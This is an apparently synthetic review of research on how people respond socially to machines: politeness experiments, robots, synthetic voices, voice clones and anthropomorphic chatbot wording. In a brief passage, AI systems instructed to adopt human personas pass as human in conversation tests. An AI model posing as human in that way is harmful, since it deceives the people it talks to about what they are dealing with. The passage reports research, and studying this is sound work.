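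The experiment does not test this, because it had no new device to compare with the old one. It gives a reason to doubt that people are polite to desktop computers, but no evidence that they are polite to anything else.

Novelty in the everyday sense does not by itself explain the original finding, which was a difference between the groups. Heyselaar suggests that enthusiasm for something new may have caused the highly positive ratings in the early experiments. But that enthusiasm should have raised the ratings in both groups, since both had used a talkative computer. Novelty would explain the difference only if people were also more inclined to spare the feelings of an unfamiliar machine, which is a separate claim.

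The other support comes from earlier studies, which Heyselaar sorts by whether the technology was new at the time. She points out that people responded socially to a car's voice system in 2005, to Amazon's assistant Alexa, and to a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, all of which were new. They did not do so in a 2003 study of what she calls a text-based chatbot, or with robots in 2021. Counting robots as new in 2016 but familiar in 2021 seems hard to justify without already knowing the results. The 2003 study, by Tourangeau and colleagues, also tested pictures and voices added to web and telephone surveys rather than a chatbot. Each of its three experiments had more than 1,000 participants, and together they found only one effect, which was very small.

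One older study conflicts with the idea that people respond less socially to computers as they become familiar with them. Lombard and Xu report that when Johnson and colleagues tested flattery by a computer in 2004, people with more computer experience responded to it more warmly. However, Heyselaar lists the same study among those that found no social response, so specialists disagree about what it showed.

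Chance explains the results of the two politeness experiments at least as well. The smaller experiment, with 10 people per group, may have found a very large effect where none existed or greatly exaggerated a small one, and the bigger experiment didn't reproduce the result.

### Robots that ask for ratings

FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry for *Are People Polite to Computers?*, the journal version of the politeness experiment. The entry records one repetition, by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), and marks it as failed. The atlas does not list Heyselaar's.

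Leichtmann and Nitsch adapted the experiment by replacing the computer with a robot. Each of 107 students at a German military university sat opposite Pepper, a humanoid robot, and talked with it for about a minute and a half. Pepper gestured, asked about pets and favourite colours, and said that it found the bare laboratory walls uncomfortable and planned to paint them glitter-pink. An operator in another room controlled Pepper without the students' knowledge. Afterwards, either Pepper, a smaller humanoid robot called NAO or a tablet computer read out questions about Pepper and the conversation, and the students answered aloud.

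On a five-point scale, students rated Pepper's likability at an average of 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when NAO asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. They rated the conversation highest with the tablet. None of these differences was significant. Pepper's higher likability rating when it asked than when NAO did is consistent with politeness (d = 0.41), and the plausible range (−0.07 to 0.88) includes a sizeable effect. But if students had been polite to Pepper, they should also have rated it lower when the tablet asked, and they rated it about the same.

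With about 36 people per group, the formula above gives 80% power only for effects of roughly 0.66 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a smaller one. The tablet also spoke, so it was a less neutral questioner than a sheet of paper. Nothing went wrong in the conversation, so the students may have had no criticism to hold back.

The students felt a stronger sense that someone was with them when Pepper asked the questions than when the tablet did (d = 0.72), but they did not give kinder answers. This is a reason not to treat reported social presence as a substitute for measuring behaviour. The students also said they had thought little about the programmer but moderately about "the human behind the machine". This complicates the argument over whether people have a programmer in mind, since they can think about the people responsible without picturing anyone writing code.

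Results with telephones are no clearer. Carolus and colleagues had 108 people use a smartphone and then rate it on that phone, on another one or on their own. The first two groups, whose comparison matches the original experiment, gave almost the same ratings (d = 0.015). People who answered on their own phone were more critical, by 0.57. Heyselaar counts this as a study that found a social response, but that reading assumes people confide in their own phone as they might in a friend. They may simply have compared the test phone with the familiar one in their hand.

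### Pens, routers and returned favours

Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) show in *One size fits all?* how borrowing a test from research on people can go wrong. They used the social mindfulness task, which tests everyday consideration. A participant takes one of three objects, such as two blue pens and a black one, before somebody else chooses from the rest. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the other person a choice of colour.

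In their first experiment, 32 people took home Cozmo, a small toy robot that displays emotions and recognises faces, and spent at least 20 minutes a day with it for three days. None had dealt with a social robot before. They did the task on the first and last days, sometimes choosing only for themselves and sometimes knowing that Cozmo would choose next. Knowing that Cozmo would choose next made no difference on either day, although people found the robot more human-like by the end.

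That could mean that people show no consideration for robots, or that they saw no use in leaving a robot a choice of pens. Nientimp and colleagues therefore asked 180 people to rate how useful various objects would be to a human and to a robot, on a scale from 0 to 10. The objects in the standard task averaged 5.76 for humans and 1.30 for robots. In a second experiment, 200 people did the task with objects that had scored about equally for both, such as routers, USB sticks and cable pliers. People now made considerate choices about as often for a robot partner as for a human one.

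For half of the participants, the experimenters described both partners as having emotions and intentions. This seemed to increase consideration for the human partner (by 11.3 percentage points over the baseline, against 2.6 with a neutral description) but not for the robot (7.0 against 6.8). A designer who advertises a household robot as having emotions and intentions should not count on people treating it better.

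Unlike the first experiment, the second had no condition in which people chose with nobody waiting. Its baseline came instead from trials with two objects of each colour. Someone clicking at random would take a given colour half the time in those trials, but would take one of the matching pair two-thirds of the time when there were only three objects. Some of the apparent consideration could therefore have come from people who weren't paying attention.

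*How human are our machines?* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, re-examined two other early findings. People who saw a robot as a teammate did not feel or act more like part of a team than people who did not see it that way. In the 1990s, American participants had helped a plain computer after it helped them, but in the thesis, people did not return a robot's help, even when it had a face.

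### A program or a person next door

Most of the experiments so far had no group of participants who interacted with a person, or believed they did, so they could not show whether people treat machines the way they treat people.

In 2003, Shechtman and Horowitz had 130 students each discuss the 12 items in the desert survival problem by typing to a partner. Half believed the partner was a computer program, and half believed it was a student in the next room. Both groups received replies from the same table of prepared comments, so only their belief about the partner differed.

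Participants who thought their partner was a person wrote longer comments than those who thought it was a program (35 words against 28) and spent more time on each. They also made more remarks that concerned the relationship as well as the task, such as compliments, commands, requests for an opinion and sarcasm. These averaged 11.9 per conversation with a supposed person and 2.8 with a supposed program, a difference of more than one standard deviation. Two readers who were not told which kind of partner each participant believed they had were able to guess it correctly 79% of the time.

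The contrast was starkest among assertive students whose partner bossed them about. Those who thought the partner was a person argued back, making nearly three hostile remarks each on average, while the same sentences hardly bothered those who thought it was a program.

This is strong evidence against the claim that people treat computers and people alike. A weaker claim could still be true, because students made a few social remarks even when they thought they were writing to a program. Those remarks may have been mindless habit, but Shechtman and Horowitz note that it may also be difficult to use everyday language without them. For example, "What do you think?" is a natural way to end a message to either a person or a program.

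The students were less sociable when they believed they were talking to a machine, but they rated the supposed program and the supposed person as equally expert. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that disclosure will correct misplaced trust, although these students had no independent way to tell how good the advice was.

Later comparisons have also found that people can apply the same social rule to machines and humans yet rate the two differently overall. In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, people rated a polite giver of feedback as more benevolent than a blunt one, and rated the chatbot as less benevolent than the human.

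People's behaviour towards machines and humans may differ less than their feelings about them. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) combined 943 results from 327 studies that compared robots, chatbots and algorithms with human staff in marketing. Customers could be sceptical of the machines, yet they valued the machines' performance and chose or bought much as they would have from a person. This does not show that they were responding socially, because a shopper may take a recommendation simply because the product looks suitable, and some of the systems were algorithms, which need no human-like cues. Gelbrich and colleagues also found that the conditions that help a machine match a person differ between robots, chatbots and algorithms, and that the same condition sometimes has opposite effects, so laboratory results for robots may not apply well to chatbots.

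### Newer chatbots and a scooter app

The chatbots of the 2010s mostly chose from prepared replies, but many people have since become used to ones that write their own. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) describes a near-replication, one that changes parts of the original procedure, of a 2019 study by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen. The 2019 study examined "conversational human voice", a personal, informal style of writing. The replication's purpose was partly to test whether the earlier result still held after the rapid change in chatbots.

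The repetition reproduced part of the earlier result. Messages in the conversational style still increased social presence, and through it improved people's opinion of the brand, but the effects were generally smaller. The style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed, and whether people already knew the brand made no significant difference.

The smaller effects may mean that people have grown used to chatty software, but replications often find smaller effects than the original studies even when circumstances haven't changed. The evidence that a feeling of presence affects people's opinion of a brand is also weaker than the evidence that writing style affects the feeling of presence, because experimenters can randomly assign a style but not a feeling. People who already like a brand may be more likely to feel that presence when they use its chatbot.

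Another recent study, *CASA renovations* (Ratan, Jang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a cue on one device affects how people see a different one. The researchers varied the social cues in the phone app for a rental e-scooter, in one online experiment with videos and another with actual riders. A more social app gave people a better opinion of the scooter, perhaps because it made the scooter itself seem more human-like.

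Neither phone apps nor rental scooters were new by 2025, so the result fits poorly with the novelty account. Whether such a cue helps or misleads depends on what people infer from it. The next customer benefits if riders park the scooter more carefully, but riders are misled if they conclude that it has good brakes, because the app gives no information about the brakes.

### Habits learned from machines

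Writers on the subject have been slow to take account of the failed repetitions. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) still describes people's politeness to computers as an established finding, though it adds that the early experiments typically involved single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules. Other researchers had begun to revise the theory before Heyselaar's result.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, start from the idea of a script, a remembered sequence of actions for a familiar situation, such as ordering a beer in a bar. In the original theory, people mindlessly apply to computers the scripts they learned with other people. Gambino and colleagues think this was more likely when people had no other scripts to use. After decades of dealing with machines, people have also learned scripts for them, which they follow just as mindlessly.

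Someone who barks "Stop!" at a smart speaker is following such a script. They do it because they have learned that one word is enough, not because they have considered that the speaker has no feelings.

This explanation accounts well for Shechtman and Horowitz's result that people were businesslike when writing to a program and more sociable when writing to someone they believed was a person. It can also account for Heyselaar's result, since by 2022 people had filled in many forms on computers and had no habit of flattering computers. It also allows people to respond more socially to a machine than to a person in some respects. Gambino and colleagues mention an experiment in which a robot and a human followed the same script, and people described the robot as making a connection and the human as impersonal.

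The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. If people are polite to a machine, researchers can conclude that they used a script for dealing with people, and if they are not, that they used one for dealing with machines. To make a prediction, researchers need to know beforehand which scripts people have. Gambino and colleagues accept this and recommend open-ended research to identify the scripts, along with studies that follow people over time. They also suggest, though this is still speculation, that people who get used to giving orders to machines could become curter with one another.

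### Stronger cues and two routes

Lombard and Xu put more weight on the machine than on the user's history. They rank faces and human-sounding voices above wording as cues. This ranking is part of a larger theory, which they call "media are social actors" and set out in nine propositions.

Lombard and Xu think people can come to respond socially to machines in two ways. When a machine has many strong cues, such as a lifelike face and a natural voice, people respond before they have thought about it, which Lombard and Xu call mindless anthropomorphism. When the cues are few and weak, a response takes some imagination, as when a driver names a much-loved car. They call this mindful anthropomorphism. Earlier researchers had treated mindlessness and anthropomorphism as rival explanations, but this scheme allows for both.

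A plain desktop computer that displays text has no strong cues, so the theory is consistent with people feeling no need to be polite to one. The robot results are harder to reconcile with it. The theory holds that one strong cue, such as a face, is enough to make a machine seem like a social actor. Pepper had a face, gestures and a human-like shape, and the Amsterdam robot had a face. Yet people were not measurably kinder to Pepper and did not return the other robot's help. Defenders of the theory could reply that the students did feel Pepper's presence more strongly, and that feeling a presence need not change what people do, as Lombard and Xu themselves say.

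They also argue that a study in which people do not treat machines as humans would not refute the theory, because people also behave differently towards children, strangers and friends. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. The first proposition, that every media technology has at least some potential to bring out a social response, adds to this difficulty. Lombard and Xu see a faint social element even in using a hammer, whereas Gambino and colleagues would exclude a stapler with googly eyes, because nobody could take it for a source of conversation. The proposition that stronger cues bring stronger responses, other things being equal, is much easier to test.

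### Results that would separate the accounts

The accounts agree about much of the existing evidence but predict different results in experiments that nobody has yet used to decide between them.

| Account | When people should be most polite | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | When the kind of device is unfamiliar | People are as polite to familiar devices as to new ones |
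| Machine scripts | When they have not yet learned other habits with that kind of device | Distracting experienced users makes them more polite |
| Cue strength | When the device has a face or a human-sounding voice, whether or not it is new | A face or voice makes no difference |
| The original effect was a fluke or an exaggeration | Hardly ever | A large experiment finds a clear difference |

The distraction test is meant to distinguish between two reasons Gambino and colleagues give for why a study might find no social response. Participants may have noticed that they were dealing with a machine and deliberately treated it as one, or they may have followed a habitual script for dealing with machines without thinking. Suppose half of the participants have to keep a long number in mind while they rate a chatbot. Deliberate correction takes attention, so if that is what normally stops people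 from being polite, the distracted group should give kinder ratings. Following a habit takes very little attention, so if that is the reason, distraction should not change the ratings.

The novelty and machine-script explanations are harder to tell apart, because both predict that people become less polite with experience. But under the novelty explanation the response simply fades, whereas a script depends on what people have learned from using particular machines. Experimenters could test this by having one group spend a month with an assistant that works better when users explain themselves fully, and another with one that needs only single words. If people learn scripts, the two groups should then treat a new assistant differently, but if the novelty wears off, they should treat it the same way. The groups would have to be assigned at random, because people who already use chatbots heavily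 differ from others in too many ways.

Lew and Walther (2023) compared the script approach with another rival explanation, based on expectations. It holds that who sends a message matters as much as what it says, because people expect different things from a machine and a person and react when either one surprises them. For example, a customer who doesn't expect jokes from a bank's chatbot may be pleased by one, but not notice the same joke from a bank clerk. To test this, an experimenter can label identical messages as coming from a machine or a person, as Shechtman and Horowitz did, and also measure beforehand what people expect.

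Researchers would also have to agree on what to measure. *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 81 studies presented at conferences on virtual agents between 2013 and 2018. The studies used 89 questionnaires, 76% of which appeared in only one paper. When a repeated experiment gives a different result, the reason may be that the researchers measured something different. Fitrianie and colleagues offer a common questionnaire, with a long version of 90 items and a short one of 24. It would make studies easier to compare, though it records only what people say about an experience.

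Such experiments would need many people. To find out whether a new device brings out more politeness than an old one, a researcher needs two groups for each device, and has to compare the gap in politeness between one pair of groups with the gap between the other. Both gaps are uncertain, so the comparison is more uncertain than either, and the 2 in the power formula becomes a 4. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the gaps with 80% power would take about 780 people in each group, or more than 3,000 in total. Most robot laboratories could not run an experiment that large, but it would be feasible online with a chatbot.

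## Experiments on the voice itself

If Lombard and Xu are right that a human-sounding voice is a strong cue, it should change how people respond even to a familiar machine. Researchers have tested this by keeping the words the same and comparing speech with text, human speech with mechanical speech, and voices that suit a face or body with voices that don't.

### What a voice carries

A passenger on a noisy plane may be able to tell that the couple behind are arguing without catching a word. *Voice in Human-Agent Interaction* (Seaborn, Miyake and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to distinguish speech (the words) from voice (how they sound). Voice includes pitch, loudness, rhythm, pauses, stress, the rise and fall of pitch across a sentence, and timbre, the quality that makes two voices at the same pitch sound different.

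Listeners use these features to guess who is speaking and in what mood. A low pitch suggests a man, slow and flat speech suggests sadness or tiredness, and an accent suggests where someone grew up. These guesses are fairly accurate for people, because a human voice comes from a body of a certain age and sex. But a designer chooses the pitch and accent of synthetic speech, so a listener learns nothing about a device from the fact that it sounds like a calm middle-aged woman.

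People form a picture of the speaker from the voice. In one of the 89 papers that Seaborn and colleagues surveyed, participants drew the body they imagined for each voice. They drew ears, eyes and noses for the human-like voices and wheels for the synthetic ones.

### Speech against text

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested 2,165 American adults using the same procedure as in their 2026 study of age differences. Both studies compared text alone with text plus a synthetic voice, and the use of "I" with the use of "the system".

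The voice raised ratings of human-likeness by less than one point on the 25-point scale. The reported t value of 3.85 implies an effect size of about 0.17, below the conventional threshold for a small effect. As in the 2026 study, the voice made identical answers seem more accurate, though less so than average for questions about medication and careers. The voice did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the system overall or, in general, whether they said they would check an answer elsewhere.

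Participants who rated the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy, but that could be because some people rate everything generously. The experimenters assigned the voice at random, and it raised ratings of human-likeness without measurably raising ratings of trustworthiness. But the increase in human-likeness was so small that any resulting change in trust may have been too small to detect.

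The people who heard the voice could also read the answer on the screen, so the experiment tested the effect of adding speech to text, which differs from using a smart speaker with no screen. Hearing and reading the same answer may also make it more convincing, regardless of who or what seems to be speaking.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, describe the move from text to voice as a sudden jump in risk, because a voice makes people perceive a machine as a person even when they know it isn't one. The effect of 0.17 in the experiment by Cohn and colleagues is too small to call a jump, but the voice in that experiment read out a script and could not react to how the user sounded, whereas current speech systems can. Gausen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Voorveld and colleagues in which synthetic speech that responded to what the user had said persuaded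 people more than equivalent text.

In a 2003 experiment with 100 people, which Seaborn and colleagues include in their survey, participants disclosed less about themselves to a synthetic voice than to a text version of the same system. Synthetic voices were much more obviously mechanical then, so this result may not apply to a modern assistant.

### Human speech against mechanical speech

In most of the studies that Seaborn and colleagues surveyed, people liked human voices better than synthetic ones. The results for trust were mixed. The human voice was the most trusted in one experiment with 89 people, but had no effect on perceived trustworthiness in another with 640.

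Seaborn and colleagues conclude that people prefer human-like voices and that these voices are more effective, but their survey supports the claim about preference better than the claim about effectiveness. In one paper, students performed better after hearing a human voice, but two others found no difference in learning. Human and synthetic voices were also equally persuasive in one experiment and equally good at reducing stress in another.

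Clarity may explain some of the advantage human voices have. In an experiment with 140 people, students learned equally well from a human voice and a modern synthetic one, and less well from an older synthetic one. If learning depended on the speaker being human, the modern synthetic voice should have done worse too. Aoki, Cohn and Zellou found that listeners understood synthetic voices less well than human ones, and that a deliberately clear speaking style helped synthetic voices more than human ones. Listeners understood both kinds of voice less well when they saw a picture of a device, which suggests that what people think is speaking can affect what they hear.

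A mechanical voice can be useful. People watching a robot that needed help were more likely to give it commands if it had a synthetic voice rather than a human one. The synthetic voice may have reminded them that the robot needed instructions, whereas a human voice might have led them to assume that it could manage on its own.

Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, tested whether the voice or the body matters more. They recruited 800 people online, about 100 for each version of a three-minute video. In the video, a woman plans a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto, which is either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot. Otto had one of four voices:

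- a recording of a man
- the same recording, altered to sound robotic
- a voice from a modern AI speech generator
- the more mechanical voice built into Apple's computers.

Thirty-two people complained that the altered recording was unclear, weird or unpleasant, and Haresamudram and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. Of the other three voices, the human recording and the AI voice made Otto seem more human-like and likeable than the mechanical voice did. People liked the AI voice as much as the human recording.

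The body mattered less, and Otto unexpectedly seemed slightly more human-like as a speaker than as a robot with eyes and a mouth. This doesn't fit well with Lombard and Xu's view that a face is a strong cue, though the robot's face showed expression only through lights.

Neither the voice nor the body had a significant effect on trust. Haresamudram and colleagues measured trust in Otto as if it were a person (such as trust in its integrity) and as if it were a tool (such as trust in its reliability), and the two scores were about the same.

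With about 200 people per voice, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 or more. Otto also completed the booking in every video, and trust was high, typically 5 or 6 out of 7. A pleasant voice might matter more after a mistake. Haresamudram and colleagues also filled the groups one at a time over two weeks instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

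### Faces, voices and the word "I"

The consistency principle is the idea that people expect a speaker's features to match and find it jarring when they don't, such as when a human face is paired with a robotic voice. If this is true, making one feature of a machine more human can make the machine worse overall.

In *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*, Gong and Nass (2007) had a talking face on a screen ask 80 American undergraduates nine intimate questions, such as what they felt most guilty about. The students typed their answers. The face was either a drama student on video or Baldi, a computer-animated head, and the voice was either the drama student's or a synthetic one. For the human face with the synthetic voice, the drama student learned to move his lips in time with the computer's speech.

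Every student could tell which faces and voices were synthetic. These are the averages for men and women together, with 20 students in each row:

| Face | Voice | Words per answer | Trust, out of 7 | Seconds per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 17.7 | 4.96 | 4.2 |
| Human | Synthetic | 11.2 | 4.35 | 5.1 |
| Synthetic | Human | 9.0 | 4.30 | 5.1 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 11.3 | 4.96 | 4.2 |

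Students trusted the mismatched speakers less and took almost a second longer to make each rating of them. Gong and Nass compare the delay to the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "blue" is printed in red. Women also found the mismatched speakers stranger and more disturbing, while men showed no such pattern.

The most useful comparison for a designer is between the two rows with the animated face, because the human voice was clearer and more pleasant and so might have seemed the obvious choice. Students rated the face with the human voice 0.66 points lower on trust, a larger difference than chance would normally produce in groups of this size. They also wrote 2.3 fewer words per answer, but answer length varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance.

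Students gave the two matched speakers the same trust rating but wrote over 50% more to the human one. Gong and Nass counted the words because people tend to disclose more to someone they trust. If the word counts reflect trust, the questionnaire did not detect a large difference in it. Students may also have written more for other reasons, such as feeling that a short reply to a human face was rude.

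Gong and Nass then gave another 80 people a task in which the speech was harder to understand. Mismatched speakers again slowed people's ratings and put women off, but how well people understood depended on how clear the voice was. So a designer should probably choose the clearest voice for giving directions, even if it doesn't match the face.

In the Otto experiment, by contrast, no combination of voice and body did especially well or badly. Neither of Otto's bodies was human, and people may have no firm idea how a smart speaker should sound. The principle may apply mainly to realistic faces, for which people have strong expectations.

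Words can conflict with a voice too. Sproat (2006) reviewed *Wired for Speech*, a book in which Nass and Scott Brave collect their experiments on voice systems. Their experiments on the word "I" led them to advise that a system with a synthetic voice should not use it. They argued that "I" implies the speaker is a person, which a synthetic voice contradicts. They also advised against following a recorded "Good morning, Ms." with the customer's name in a synthetic voice. Sproat, who worked on speech synthesis, remarked that engineers had long known about the problem with mixing voices this way.

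Mixing human and synthetic speech can also harm performance without users noticing. Seaborn and colleagues describe an experiment by Gong and Lai in which 24 people used a system that either mixed the two or used only synthetic speech. Participants performed worse with the mixture, but thought they had done better and found it easier to use. The sample was small, but the result suggests that designers shouldn't choose a voice just by asking users which version works best for them.

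The experiment by Cohn and colleagues gives some idea of whether "I" still seems out of place in a synthetic voice. If it does, "I" should have lowered ratings among people who heard the voice, compared with people who only read the text. It had no such effect on ratings of human-likeness or overall trustworthiness. "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but it had the opposite effect on answers about careers, so these results don't support a general rule. The effect on medication answers deserves a follow-up.

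Cohn and colleagues did not include a recorded human voice, so they could not test whether "I" suits a human voice better than a synthetic one. Their synthetic voice was also far more natural than those of 2005, so it may no longer have sounded artificial enough for "I" to seem out of place.

### Telling synthetic speech from human speech

Nass and Brave gave their advice when listeners could easily recognise synthetic speech. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they still can. British listeners heard single sentences and decided whether each came from a person or from AI. The AI voices were made with speech-generation software from the company ElevenLabs. Some were generic voices that the software had invented, and others were clones of particular people's voices. Each clone needed only about four minutes of recordings.

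*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports a larger test in which 300 people judged clones and recordings of 220 American speakers.

| Test | AI voices that listeners took for human | Human voices that listeners took for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices (50 listeners) | 41% | 19% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones (50 listeners) | 58% | 38% |
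| Barrington and colleagues, clones (300 listeners) | 39% | 33% |

It takes both columns to show how well people can tell the voices apart, because someone who answers "human" every time makes no errors with human voices. Researchers combine the columns into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of human voices called human) − z(share of AI voices called human)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A listener who hears no difference between human and artificial voices has a d′ of 0. For the clones in Lavan and colleagues' test, d′ = z(0.62) − z(0.58) = 0.31 − 0.20, or about 0.1. For the generic voices, the average d′ was 1.3, so people could often tell them apart from human voices.

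Two tests by Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings. Listeners called these recordings human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic but only 62% of the time when the others were clones, so convincing imitations made people doubt real voices. In a third test, which mixed all the voices together, listeners called clones human 70% of the time and real people 72%.

Barrington and colleagues' listeners did better with clones than Lavan and colleagues' listeners, probably because they had more cues. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and hesitations from both the human and AI recordings. In Barrington and colleagues' test, people were more accurate with longer clips and with unscripted speech.

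Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both, without knowing that some of the clips were AI-generated. When one clip was a real voice and the other was its clone, they typically said "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely mistook two real people with similar voices for the same person.

People's accuracy at telling synthetic voices from human ones varies between studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that people were right 60% to 80% of the time in many earlier tests. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used recordings of scam calls, they were right only 37.5% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% on an even mix of clips, so these listeners may have relied on misleading cues. They judged partly by emotion and manner of speaking, which speech generators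 can increasingly imitate. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that people cannot reliably detect synthetic speech without help.

Evidence is mixed on whether training helps listeners recognize AI voices. Some earlier research found that it did, but in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a short course changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices without making their answers more accurate.

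### Conversation gives machines away

Holding a conversation takes more than reading a sentence well. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people in conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with nine speech systems from 2025, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini. Then 397 listeners judged whether the second speaker in a recording was human. They judged the systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. In recordings of two people, they judged the second speaker human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

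Li and colleagues instructed many of the systems to play a human role, removed conversations in which the systems revealed that they were machines, and evened out the pauses. Listeners still usually recognised the systems as machines. Their replies were close to human in logic and memory of the conversation, but they sounded artificial because their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath.

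Text doesn't carry those signs. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people exchange typed messages for five minutes with a person and a program, then decide which was the person. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human-like persona. This figure is not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' results, because their listeners judged one speaker at a time and did not take part in the conversation. But together the experiments suggest that in 2025 listeners could tell from the voice that a system was a machine, even when its words could pass for a person's.

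This may not last, because the conversations date from 2025 and speech systems have improved quickly. But listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar, so people may also get better at noticing.

### Consistency when the voice passes for human

The consistency principle depends on listeners noticing a mismatch. If they mistake a synthetic voice for a human one, "I" will sound natural, and the original reason for avoiding the word disappears. The advice about faces changes too, because a realistic synthetic voice should suit a human face.

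The conflict may instead be between how a system sounds and what it does. Lavan and colleagues point out that users may become frustrated when a human-sounding assistant behaves like a machine. They also mention the opposite risk, that people will tell the machine too much or trust it too much because they think it has human feelings.

Designers also have a reason to keep some jarring cues. A slightly mechanical voice reminds listeners that they are talking to a machine, even if they missed a notice at the start of the call. Nass and Brave wanted to remove mismatches because people disliked them. Making every cue human would remove them and make the system more pleasant, but it would also remove the signs that could help a user recognise it as a machine. Making every cue mechanical would be just as consistent, and in Gong and Nass's experiment, that version received the same trust rating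 as the fully human one.

### Male, female and neutral voices

A voice that passes for human usually also sounds male or female. Seaborn and colleagues found that people often reacted to a synthetic voice according to gender stereotypes. In an experiment by Nass and Brave, for example, a male or female synthetic voice on an online auction site described products that people associate with men or women. Participants found a description more believable when the voice's gender matched the stereotype for the product.

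Other studies variously found that people preferred male voices, female voices or voices of their own gender. In an experiment with 134 people, men were more likely to donate money to a robot with a female voice, while the voice made no difference to women. Because these results vary so much, and Jones and Zellou more recently found no gender effect for a computer tutor, it would be unwise to predict how a particular group of users will react.

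Nass and Brave thought a gender-neutral voice would not avoid the problem, because users found an ambiguous voice strange and responded to it worse than to a clearly male or female one. But Sproat explains that the best systems in 2005 joined pieces of recorded speech, and that altering the pitch made the result sound less natural. Listeners may therefore have disliked the distortion rather than the ambiguity, much as they disliked the robotic version of Otto's human voice. A fair test today would use a neutral voice that sounds as natural as the male and female ones.

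Listeners may also assign a gender to a voice that was meant to have none. When Baird and colleagues let 23 people choose a non-binary label for voices, the listeners disagreed about which voices it fitted. In another study, young children tended to perceive a robot with a female voice as male. A robot's appearance or job may therefore suggest a gender even if its voice doesn't.

None of this shows whether neutral voices reduce stereotyping. People might dislike a neutral voice and still take its technical advice more seriously than a woman's. To find out, researchers would have to give identical advice in male, female and neutral voices and count how often people follow it.

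### Ratings and reliance

The same gap between ratings and behaviour runs through most research on voice. Almost all of the papers that Seaborn and colleagues surveyed used questionnaires, and only about a third also recorded what people did. The main experiments on speech measured the following:

| Study | What people rated | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues | Human-likeness, accuracy, risk, trustworthiness, whether they would check | Only gave ratings |
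| Haresamudram and colleagues | Human-likeness, liking, trust | Only gave ratings |
| Gong and Nass | Trust, liking, strangeness | Disclosed personal information |
| Lavan and colleagues | Trustworthiness, dominance, realness | Classified voices as human or AI |
| Barrington and colleagues | Nothing | Classified voices and matched speakers |

People take a risk when they confide in a machine, so disclosure is a form of reliance, but it doesn't show whether they would act on the machine's advice. The trustworthiness ratings in Lavan and colleagues' study don't show this either. After hearing each voice read one sentence, and before learning that any were synthetic, listeners rated the generic AI voices slightly more trustworthy than the human ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100).

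Cohn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people invested more with a system that had a standard southern English accent than with one that had a regional accent such as Liverpool's, but only when the system gave good returns. The accent therefore did not lead people to put more money into a bad investment. Haresamudram and colleagues cite a more worrying experiment, in which a "smiling" voice worsened the calibration of trust by increasing it and keeping it high even when there was evidence that the speaker was untrustworthy.

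Voorveld and colleagues measured persuasion, which is closer to reliance than a rating is. But a persuasive voice may help or mislead people, depending on whether what it says is right. In March 2026, Gausen and colleagues described existing evaluations of voice systems as narrow and saw clear gaps in research on how people experience systems that can listen and speak at the same time.

To fill part of that gap, an experimenter could have people get answers from such a system by voice or by text, make some of the answers wrong, and record which ones people act on. The d′ formula would work here too, with accepted correct answers in place of human voices called human and accepted wrong answers in place of AI voices called human. If speech led people to accept more answers, both correct and wrong, but d′ stayed the same, the voice would have made them less cautious without changing how well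 they could tell correct answers from wrong ones. If d′ fell, they would have become worse at telling them apart, perhaps because they can't glance back at a spoken sentence. An on-screen transcript might help with that, but it would do little to make people more cautious.

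## Experiments on names, wording and warmth

A text chatbot has no voice, so it seems human mainly through its name, its picture and what it writes. Designers can change all three without retraining the model, so they are also easy to vary in an experiment.

### Human-like things that chatbots write

In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of ChatGPT's replies to users, half chosen at random and half because they contained words such as "I", "you" or "we". They also wrote 100 prompts to draw out human-like answers and gave them to several older OpenAI models. They sorted what they found into 17 behaviours in five groups.

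| Group | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inner experience | Reasoning, thinking, having a body, moral judgement | "I see" |
| Social relations | Building a connection, steering the conversation, politeness | "I apologize for the confusion" |
| Autonomy | Making decisions, having purposes, claiming rights or limits | "I made several changes to" |
| Identity | Awareness, a personal style, a helper's role, talk about itself | "my own style of interpretation" |
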